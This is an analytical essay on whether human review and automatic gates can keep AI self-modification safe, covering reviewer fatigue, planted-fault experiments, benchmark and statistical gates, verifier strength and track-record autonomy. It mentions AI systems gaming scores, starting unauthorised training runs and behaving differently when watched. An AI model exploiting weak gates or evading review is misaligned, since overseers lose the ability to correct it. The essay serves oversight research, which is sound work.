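*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has much better data, from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before merging. The paper covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month,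 2.09 times the early-2025 average of 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share approved without a comment stayed at about half.

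People were doing more reviewing in April 2026 than in early 2025, but roughly nine times as many changes got no human review. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 got no human review and 39 got a written comment from a person. By April 2026 the 100 had grown to 310, of which about 99 got no human review and 65 got a comment.

The merge rate fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues treat these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. There are several reasons not to conclude from them that the lost human review had little effect.

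A revert happens only after someone notices a fault. If fewer people read the code, they may find fewer faults, and the revert rate can stay flat while undiscovered faults increase. The rate also depends on the total number of pull requests. Reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times, but more slowly than pull requests overall. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose by 2.6 times, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those fixes dealt with old faults or new ones in AI-written code. However, in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

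For self-modification, the bigger problem is that the most important faults may be too rare to noticeably change the revert rate. Suppose a company normally reverts 3% of its changes, and the share of all changes that are seriously harmful doubles from 0.5% to 1%. The revert rate wouldn't rise at all if nobody noticed the additional harmful changes, and even if someone caught and reverted every one, it would rise only to 3.5%, which could be mistaken for normal monthly variation.

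The AI reviewers may also have caught about as many faults as the missing human reviewers would have. The people who did review AI-written code don't seem to have been less careful with it. After the mandate, AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The main problem at this company was the number of changes that got no real human attention.

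### Fatigue or justified trust

People also review an AI system's work differently as they get used to it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in open-source projects. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The pull requests hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

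One explanation is fatigue, where people stop looking after approving many harmless changes. Another is justified trust, where reviewers have correctly learned that the agents' code is good or getting better. Yu and colleagues lean towards fatigue because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. The data can't settle the question because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, they had no direct measure of code quality. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), confirms that approval rises with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, but it uses the same dataset.

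Anthropic has published both interpretations of its own users' behaviour. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked permission before running a command or editing a file, unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic read this as a change of strategy, from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when necessary (on the loop).

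That is plausible, and it matches what happened inside the company. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The interruptions are weak evidence of safety monitoring, though. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

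By August, Anthropic was emphasising fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many did so by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, which is more telling because they were clearly willing to reject something they could understand and had an opinion about. Still, many of those rejections may have been about taste rather than danger.

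Separating fatigue from justified trust requires knowing which requests were bad, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, an AI system that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring human approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

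The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with fatigue, though each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the commands, and fatigue can't explain most of those misses. More likely, they weren't treating the prompts as security decisions.

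The experiment has limits. Anthropic ran it to justify making automatic approval the default in its product, which it did a week after publishing the results. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Approving a command in passing is also much quicker than reviewing a pull request, let alone a new training process. A reviewer with an hour and a file of evidence should do far better than 13.6%, but that doesn't justify assuming the 60% or 80% catch rates in the earlier examples without measuring them.

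### Automation bias and lost skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). According to the blog essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), she argued that designers automate most of a job and leave people to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong. The more reliable the system is, the less practice people get at the job and the more they lose track of what the system is doing. When it fails, they have to handle the hardest cases with less skill and less knowledge of the situation than they had before.

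People who monitor machines are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The same essay reports a flight-simulation experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 1999. Some participants had an automated aid that warned them of problems but occasionally failed to, while others had no aid. Participants with the aid missed 41% of the anomalies. Those without it missed only 3%, so people could do the task unaided. Anthropic's experiment had no comparable group, so it can't show whether testers missed the dangerous commands because they trusted Claude or would have missed them anyway.

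At an approval gate, the line "all tests pass" can work like the faulty aid. In the earlier example, replaying old jobs couldn't reveal that some code ships in the afternoon, before the nightly tests run. A reviewer might ask when the code ships if there were no test results, but may assume somebody has already considered the timing after seeing that all the tests passed.

There is less evidence on lost skill, but it supports the same conclusion. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Using AI didn't make them significantly faster on average, and it impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, which are the main skills a reviewer needs. The experiments measured people learning something new, so they don't show that experts lose what they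 already know. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* hadn't written any code for about five months. That may do an experienced engineer little harm, but not writing code is a bigger problem for her replacement, who may never have learned to find faults by making and fixing them.

Reviewers' catch rates could therefore fall over successive versions because people have lost skill, and not only because the changes have become harder.

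### What a reviewer needs to understand

The 2024 IDAIS red line requires "explicit human approval" but doesn't specify what makes approval meaningful. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to fill that gap in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which came out of a two-day workshop. The 20 participants, from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking in several countries, reached general agreement on two thresholds and four recommendations.

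AI development crosses the first threshold when AI agents automate most of a developer's internal research and engineering. To test for this, Clymer and colleagues ask whether the company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. This is a good test because it doesn't depend on counting lines of code. If output were proportional to staff, a company would cross the threshold once AI more than doubled what each person produced. Kwa's central estimate for researchers at Anthropic is about 2.5 times, which would mean the company has already crossed the threshold, but the estimate rests on debatable assumptions about the eightfold figure.

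Two recommendations apply by that point:

- Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and make sure they are safe.
- They should have robust tools for detecting serious misuse of computing power by their own AI agents, such as an unauthorised training run.

AI development crosses the second threshold when AI agents can rapidly (for example, within a year) improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must be able to do this with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then, developers should be quickly telling their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated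 research. Their security should also be able to stop anyone, including the AI itself, from stealing the critical software.

The recommendation to understand the safety-critical details matters most for approval. Clymer and colleagues say that developers must "fully understand" how they build their models, not just know the facts. A reviewer might know that a new model was trained on 10 million examples and passed 200 safety tests. To understand the change, she would also have to be able to explain why those examples were chosen, what bad behaviour the tests would miss, and what result would have made her refuse. Clymer and colleagues add that developers shouldn't rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

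The recommendation on computing power addresses a gap in any approval scheme, because reviewers only see changes that somebody submits. An agent that started its own training run on spare machines would never ask for approval, so the company needs another way to detect the run.

Clymer and colleagues don't say how to test whether a developer understands enough, and they describe the thresholds as non-binding communication tools. Identifying the "safety-critical" details is also difficult, because an ordinary-looking change to the code that loads training data could affect everything the model learns.

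Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension "meaningless", which is too strong if comprehension means reading and understanding every line. Engineers routinely install software they haven't read, and this is sensible because many other people have tested it. But the approver does need to understand enough to judge whether the evidence covers the ways this particular change could go wrong. That might take ten minutes for the change to the agent's testing instructions and a week for a new way of scoring a model's behaviour during training. A company that expects one person to make forty decisions of the second kind each week isn't asking for meaningful approval.

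### Making limited attention count

The most obvious remedy is to rank changes by risk and have people review the riskiest. Suppose a team gets 300 changes a week and can read 30 of them properly. If it picks the 30 at random, they will include about a tenth of the bad changes, and reviewers who spot 60% of the bad changes they read will catch about 6% of the total. If the ranking puts 70% of the bad changes among the 30, the reviewers will catch 42% with the same amount of work.

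It also leaves 30% of the bad changes with no human review. A ranking works only for dangers that somebody thought of in advance, and one based on size would put the agent's single line about testing near the bottom. He and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which pull requests may skip human review, and keeping track of which code people no longer review. That record is useful because it shows where errors in the ranking would go unnoticed.

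Random deep audits could find some of those mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues propose a scheme in which independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and then give the team responsible something like an oral exam, lasting perhaps ninety minutes. The team can use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers, and it gets too little notice to catch up on work it never understood. If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on that work until the problem is fixed. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything. No company has yet reported doing this.

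If a fraction p of a company's work would fail such an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The first three rows below are Bodkin and colleagues' figures, and the last applies the same formula to a rarer problem.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
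| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 460 | 919 |

So if 25% of the work were poorly understood, 17 audits a quarter would almost certainly reveal it. The scheme is meant to detect widespread problems like this, and it would probably miss a single dangerous change. Even so, the prospect of an audit might improve ordinary reviews. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

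In these audits, Bodkin and colleagues don't expect teams to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the field understands. A team could therefore pass by explaining exactly how it retrained a model, without being able to predict how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Changes to weights therefore require testing the result as well as understanding the process.

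Planted faults would measure how often reviewers catch a bad change, which the other remedies assume. A company could insert known errors into the review queue, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and count how many the reviewers find. This catch rate is the main unknown in the earlier formula for the value of a review. A useful estimate requires a fair number of faults. If reviewers catch 18 out of 30, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. The faults also have to resemble the ones that matter, and somebody has to make sure that none of them reaches the live system. Knowing that some changes contain planted faults may keep reviewers alert. If so, the measured rate will overstate how many bad changes a team catches when it doesn't plant faults regularly, which is a reason to plant them routinely.

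Planted faults look like the best of these remedies to start with, because without a measured catch rate, a company can't tell whether ranking, rotating reviewers (which Yu and colleagues suggest) or giving people more time has helped.

AI-assisted review is the remedy companies have adopted fastest. It can cover every change, and it doesn't get tired. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. But AI-assisted review moves part of the trust to another AI, which Clymer and colleagues say needs a compelling justification. If the AI points out suspicious lines and a person makes the decision, the flight-simulation result suggests that the person may stop looking for anything the AI doesn't point out. Having reviewers write down their own concerns before they see the AI's list would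 help, though it would save less time.

If the AI makes the decision, the reliability of the approval depends on the AI's error rate, which the next section examines. Anthropic's one-third figure doesn't establish that rate, because it comes from an AI checking people's work. The company describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in code they wrote themselves. At a company where Claude both writes most of the code and reviews it, how many of its own mistakes Claude catches matters more.

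## Can an automatic check replace the human reviewer?

In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the company's automatic classifier caught far more of them than the human testers did. So for some decisions, a verifier already does better than a person clicking through prompts. A verifier is a test, program, proof checker or AI judge that automatically decides whether a change is acceptable. But changes to an AI system are harder to judge than single commands, and the verifiers proposed for them range from requiring a mathematical proof to requiring a higher benchmark score.

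### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The program starts with one part that interacts with the outside world and collects rewards, and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites, each with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the program alone. When an attempt succeeds, the program makes the rewrite, even if this replaces the proof searcher.

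The proofs start from axioms that the builders supply. These describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial code is, how the environment may respond, and what counts as utility, taking into account the resources that computing uses. Some proofs are fairly easy. For example, if a tiny edit would double the speed of part of the proof searcher, the machine can prove the edit worthwhile without calculating its exact utility.

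Leaving the program alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a successful proof also shows that waiting isn't better. The proof covers the effects on later self-modifications too. If the axioms are true, this is close to the guarantee Yudkowsky hoped for, one that would hold through a billion changes. People make their decisions beforehand, when they write the axioms and the utility function, and they don't approve any of the changes that follow. The machine can change the utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standards of the old one.

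Today's AI systems don't come with axioms like these. To prove that it should run fewer tests, the coding agent from the earlier example would need to know how often an edit to one file breaks another, when code ships, and how much an error harms a customer. Schmidhuber allows for probabilities, so the agent wouldn't need certainty. According to *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the practical difficulty is obtaining the required model and proof for a complex learning system. The agent's behaviour also depends on billions of weights, and nobody can work out from them how it will apply a new instruction to thousands of jobs it hasn't seen. Even a tool that seems to help an agent running on one model can confuse an agent running on another.

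Engineers constantly adopt changes on evidence short of proof. This contradicts Schmidhuber's argument that these limits shouldn't worry anyone because, if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove, which for current systems would be nearly all of them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version remained out of reach until capable language-model agents arrived, and the systems people then built relied on testing.

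### Benchmark scores instead of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best known of these systems. The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model that never changes and some editable code around it, including one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, a fixed program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent then takes the benchmark, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

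After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from open-source projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system found better ways to edit files and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Versions without self-modification or without the archive did worse.

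The gains carried over to another benchmark and another language model, so they weren't just luck or a close fit to one benchmark. The agent produced by the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, though it had never trained on that benchmark. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent using the same model. But scores can mislead, and in a separate experiment one change earned a perfect score without fixing the problem the score was meant to measure.

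No human approved the individual changes. Zhang and colleagues relied on sandboxes, time limits, monitoring and a record of every version, and the agents couldn't edit the program that ran the archive. They also weren't deploying the agents, so they could be lenient. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the eventual best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a check that accepted only improvements would have rejected them. The *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) survey describes a later design, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that judges an agent by its descendants, which avoids this problem. A company could likewise keep a disappointing version for experiments while setting a much stricter standard for deployment.

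### How much evidence is a higher score?

Suppose a new version of an agent has a true success rate of 48%, compared with 50% for the old one. If a company tests each version on 60 tasks, with independent results, the worse one will score higher nearly 40% of the time. Reusing the same tasks each round makes the check less reliable, because a system that learns from its results gradually fits those tasks in particular. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds that if an agent can keep expanding the range of changes open to it, a better validation score is enough only if that range stays limited relative to the available data.

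Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, let agents revise their own reasoning steps, memory and workflows for 30 rounds, on three benchmarks with two language models. When an automatic check accepted any change that raised the validation score, 45.59% of the accepted changes were no improvement on separate test questions.

A stricter gate can demand statistical evidence. Wu and colleagues set an error budget for the whole series of changes, for example a 5% chance of ever accepting one that isn't an improvement. Each test then uses up part of the budget. On one of their schedules, the permitted chance of error at attempt k is:

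0.05 / (k × (k + 1))

The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and the total never exceeds 5% however many attempts are made. As with any approval gate, this works only if the system can't alter the test data, the evaluator or the record of how much budget is left.

A check this strict needs a lot of data. By Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 59,000 fresh test cases are enough to give a real two-point improvement a 90% chance of acceptance at the first attempt. At the tenth attempt, the figure is about 92,000. For a ten-point improvement, about 2,400 are enough at the first attempt. More efficient tests may need fewer, but Gao and colleagues had only 200 validation questions per benchmark. When they tried two gates of this type, one accepted no changes and the other accepted three across all its runs.

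The paper's gate, TRUST, limits the proportion of accepted changes that are bad rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. It reduced the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement to 2.78%, and the agents' scores rose by an average of 24.84 percentage points. However, the average gain with the careless gate works out at about 23.6 points, and that gate scored higher in two of the six combinations of benchmark and model. Its bad changes evidently did limited damage, which later changes mostly made up for. A strict gate is much more useful where one bad change can do lasting harm, which these benchmarks don't measure.

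TRUST's formal guarantee is also much weaker than its measured results. With the settings Gao and colleagues used, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes will lower the true score by ten points or more. Even this depends on an assumption about how much reusing questions inflates the scores, which they can't yet estimate from data. Tolerating small losses also lets them accumulate, a problem called "bio-creep" in earlier research on updating medical models, which Wu and colleagues cite. TRUST is cautious in practice, though, and accepted only 11% to 21% of the real improvements, depending on the setting.

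### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

More data reduces errors due to chance, but part of the difficulty is logical. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat an AI system as a program and a gate as another program that always stops and outputs yes or no. They call a gate sound if it accepts only genuine improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. Their main theorem is that no gate can be both sound and complete for every possible pair of current system and proposed replacement.

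The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and otherwise it scores 0. Let the current system, p, output 0, so that its score is 0. Now consider a proposed replacement, q, which runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q and then goes against the verdict:

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate has accepted a non-improvement.
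- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate has rejected a genuine improvement.

The program q refers to itself, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result, guarantees that such a program exists. So every gate misjudges at least one proposal. Randomizing the gate's decisions doesn't help if it must still judge every proposal correctly with probability at least two-thirds. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the proposal it misjudges harder to find, but the proposal still exists. Moser and colleagues also show that the problem remains even if the gate only has to pick one improvement from a list that contains some.

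The guarantees hold again if the company limits how long each candidate may run during scoring, how many candidates the gate considers, and how long the system may take to produce each one. The gate can then try them all. The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than one candidate is allowed. Real evaluations usually have limits like these.

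But the gate is then perfect only at measuring the time-limited score. Suppose an agent can solve all ten tasks in a benchmark, but too slowly for the time limit. Its measured score is 0, although its true score is 10. An update makes it fast enough at one task but unable to do another, so the measured score rises to 1 while the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, the agent solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so its true score has halved even though the gate measured the time-limited score correctly every time. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

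The theorem concerns gates that have to handle every possible program, so it doesn't show that any particular gate is bad. A gate can easily be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. A Gödel machine is sound if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that any proof-based gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements.

### Does the limit apply to people?

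Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate isn't a program that is certain to stop with an answer. They take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But a human reviewer can fall outside the theorems' assumptions and still be unreliable, as Anthropic's testers were when they let through most of the dangerous commands.

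As with the earlier result about performance targets, the limit still applies if the reviewer follows a fixed procedure, such as a written checklist, or if a program could predict the reviewer's decisions exactly. People usually aren't that predictable, but unpredictability is an odd quality to rely on in a reviewer.

A human reviewer's advantage is access to information that the verifier lacks, not an ability to solve problems that no program can. A verifier that replays old jobs couldn't detect that some code ships in the afternoon, before the nightly tests, but an engineer who knows the release schedule might think of it. Her knowledge helps little if she looks only at the test results.

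### Keep the old version and measure the verifier

Every gate makes mistakes, so a company has to decide how good a gate must be and what happens when it is wrong. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) propose letting a change go live without human approval only if the company has kept the old version and has measured the verifier's strength and found that it meets a set minimum. Otherwise, the change waits for a person. This rule depends on whether the company can detect and reverse a bad change, unlike Soni's rule for policy settings, which depends on whether a change tightens or loosens control.

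Verifier strength is how closely a verifier's verdicts agree with those of a trusted reference. Wang and Qi tested an AI judge on 80 recorded attempts at simulated airline customer-service tasks. Their reference was mainly a program that checked whether the agent had left the booking database in the right state.

| | Reference passes the attempt | Reference fails the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 30 | 4 |
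| Judge fails it | 8 | 38 |

The judge was right 68 times out of 80, or 85% of the time. But accuracy can be misleading. If 95 out of 100 attempts were good, a verifier that passed everything would be 95% accurate without detecting a single failure. Wang and Qi therefore use the Matthews correlation, which multiplies the two kinds of correct verdict, subtracts the product of the two kinds of mistake, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

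(30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) ≈ 0.70

Perfect agreement scores 1, and a verifier that always gives the same answer scores 0. The score of 0.70 is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.36 to 1.00, because the mistakes came from only three tasks, which the agent attempted repeatedly.

Verifiers with almost the same strength can also tend to make different kinds of mistakes, which a single number doesn't show. An automatic check that compared the agent's actions with a reference list had a strength of 0.67, close to the judge's, but it passed 21% of the bad attempts while the judge passed 10%. If a verifier wrongly fails a good attempt, the company may miss an improvement, but wrongly passing a bad one can put a worse agent into service. Wang and Qi recommend a separate limit on wrong passes where they would be harmful. To show that its rate of wrong passes is 5% or lower,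 a verifier has to be tested on about 59 different failing tasks and catch all of them.

A verifier can also be useless without anyone noticing. Wang and Qi's company, Uniphore, used an AI judge to score how varied training data was before training a model on it. The judge was supposed to give a lower score if a few starting tasks supplied most of the examples. In one test of the version in use, with data built from three starting tasks, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data was. Wang and Qi tried 37 configurations of the check, and 9 of them gave a constant score at every level of imbalance, without reporting any error. They chose which configurations to try, so this isn't an estimate of how often AI judges fail in general. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, and both larger models responded to the imbalance on identical data.

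The company can test for this fault by deleting the information that the judge is supposed to use and seeing whether the score changes. Wang and Qi needed only 40 calls to the model to do this. They fixed the gate by giving the judge a numerical rule that capped the score at 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples. A company has to repeat the test whenever it changes the judge's model or settings, because a gate that works in one configuration can fail in another.

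### What can a company undo?

Wang and Qi require keeping the old version because, without it, reversing a mistaken change means writing a new one, which has to pass the same verifier that approved the mistake.

Wang and Qi tested this on the airline agent's instructions. The agent and the simulated customers vary slightly between runs, so even an unchanged agent got the same result on only 95% of tasks across two runs. Restoring the saved instructions also gave a 95% match with the original, so it worked as well as possible. They then hid the old instructions and had an AI write the undo. Its three attempts matched the original on 75%, 83% and 90% of another set of tasks, where an unchanged agent matched itself on 98%. The attempts resembled one another and the gate refused all three, so this is evidence only about what one kind of regenerated undo would have done if the gate had allowed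 it.

Even an exact restoration can't undo what happened while a change was live. At a real airline, a customer whose booking the agent wrongly cancelled might already have missed the flight. Three approved changes each altered the outcome of about a quarter of the 50 airline tasks. After subtracting the 8% of outcomes that would have differed by chance, the changes altered an average of 17%. Across the three changes, 18 outcomes improved and 20 got worse, so a company that watched only the average success rate would have noticed almost nothing.

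The table shows how Wang and Qi apply the rule on their own platform.

| Change | How the company undoes it | May it go live unattended? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (the prompt) | Writes back the old text | Yes, with a strong enough verifier |
| Tool definitions and skills | Writes back the old version | Yes, with a strong enough verifier |
| Weights, with the old ones saved | Switches back to the old weights | No, because the verifier is an AI judge that could fail silently |
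| Weights, with no saved copy | Needs a new change to reverse the old one | No, however strong the verifier is |

Weight changes on this platform have a saved copy, so they are recoverable by Wang and Qi's definition. The rule would allow them to go live without human approval if someone measured a verifier for them and found it strong enough. That would go far beyond the evidence, because Wang and Qi tested only changes to instructions. It would also be hard to find a trusted reference for everything that retraining a model might affect.

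### How well supported is the rule?

The rule assumes that weaker verifiers choose worse changes, but the evidence for this is inconclusive. Wang and Qi corrupted the reference's verdicts to create verifiers of known strength, then had each one choose among eight versions of the airline agent. The loss from choosing badly rose from zero at full strength to 6.7 percentage points at a strength of about zero. This trend wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23), and it didn't appear in a second set of tasks, which involved retail.

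The experiment was too small to settle the question. The versions were so similar that choosing at random would have lost only 6.9 points, and Wang and Qi estimate that they would have needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20. Strength very likely matters, because a verifier with zero strength gives no information about which version is better, but these results don't show how much is enough. Wang and Qi don't set a universal minimum, and suggest that each company work out its own from how much loss it can tolerate.

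They also argue that neither condition can make up for the other. This is a sensible default but too rigid as a principle, because a strong verifier could reasonably approve an irreversible change if the worst possible outcome were trivial. More seriously, a change can meet both conditions and still do great harm before anyone reverses it. Wang and Qi measure how many outcomes a change affects while it is live, but their rule does not limit that number or how bad any of those outcomes may be.

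Wang and Qi work for a company that sells a platform of this kind and has a commercial interest in needing fewer human approvals. They applied the rule to that platform after building it and ran the controlled experiments in simulation.

A high measured strength can also mislead if the reference misses the same errors as the verifier. The coding agent's new line about testing would easily meet the first condition, since the company keeps the old instructions. But if the company used replayed jobs as the reference, the verifier might score close to 1 and still miss the errors in code that ships before the nightly tests. Errors that later reach customers would make a better reference, but the company would have to wait for them to happen. For many changes to training, no program can give the right answer, so people would have to label examples by hand. That may still take much less work than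 approving every change, but the check would then depend on how well people judge those examples.

Wang and Qi also exclude adversarial and misaligned agents and consider only ordinary mistakes. A company can use a verifier's results on past attempts to predict how it will perform if future attempts are similar, but they may not be similar if the system behaves differently when it thinks people are watching.

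## Does a clean record show that an AI has earned more autonomy?

People who want to relax approval often suggest letting an AI system earn autonomy. If reviewers have accepted thousands of its changes and none has caused trouble, the company starts letting some through without human review. ARYA's limits on self-improvement already widen this way as the system builds a track record. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code that a person applies to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent gets a level for one class of task when its results meet that level's requirements, and loses it automatically if later results get worse. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software for scientific computing in which a person approves every job an agent submits. The developers want evidence that resubmitting repaired jobs works reliably without human correction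 before they let agents do it unattended.

A clean record proves less than it seems to, but it is a better basis for trust than the system's own confidence. It is also how people usually come to trust a new colleague.

### The rule of three

Suppose each change has the same probability p of being bad, whatever happened with the others. The chance that n changes in a row are all good is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

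(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If an AI has had no failures in n trials, statisticians use the rule of three to put a 95% upper bound of 3/n on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

After 3,000 clean changes, the upper bound on the rate of bad changes is 1 in 1,000. An agent that makes 1,000 changes a day could still be making one bad change a day on average. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the record can't show that.

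The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every fault. If reviewers notice only half, an agent with failure rate p appears to fail at a rate of p/2. A clean record of n changes limits p/2 to 3/n, so p could be as high as 6/n. The table shows how many clean changes it takes to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, and how long that takes at 1,000 changes a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Reviewers notice every fault | Reviewers notice half |
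|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 (3 days) | 6,000 (6 days) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 (1 month) | 60,000 (2 months) |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million (8 years) | 6 million (16 years) |

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught the same share of faulty changes, they could find no faults in 3,000 changes even if the AI was making about seven bad ones a day. Careless reviewers also produce clean records sooner, so a company that relies on the record alone will tend to stop reviewing earliest where its reviewers were least careful.

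### What belongs in the record

A record of approved changes depends on both the agent's proposals and the reviewers' decisions, so a company deciding whether to remove the reviewers needs to count the rejected proposals too. If an agent makes 3,050 proposals, reviewers reject 50 as harmful, and the other 3,000 cause no trouble, the approved changes have a perfect record even though 1.6% of the proposals were bad. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 proposals a day without reviewers would put about 16 bad changes into service daily.

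The starting point of the count also matters. If a company grants autonomy after any run of 3,000 clean changes and restarts the count after each fault, an agent that gets one change in 1,000 wrong will eventually qualify, on average after about 19,000 changes, or 19 days. The rule of three applies to a number of changes that the company fixed in advance, not to the best run in a longer history. Counting every fault is more honest, and one fault in 3,000 changes raises the upper bound only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000.

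### Failures too rare to test for

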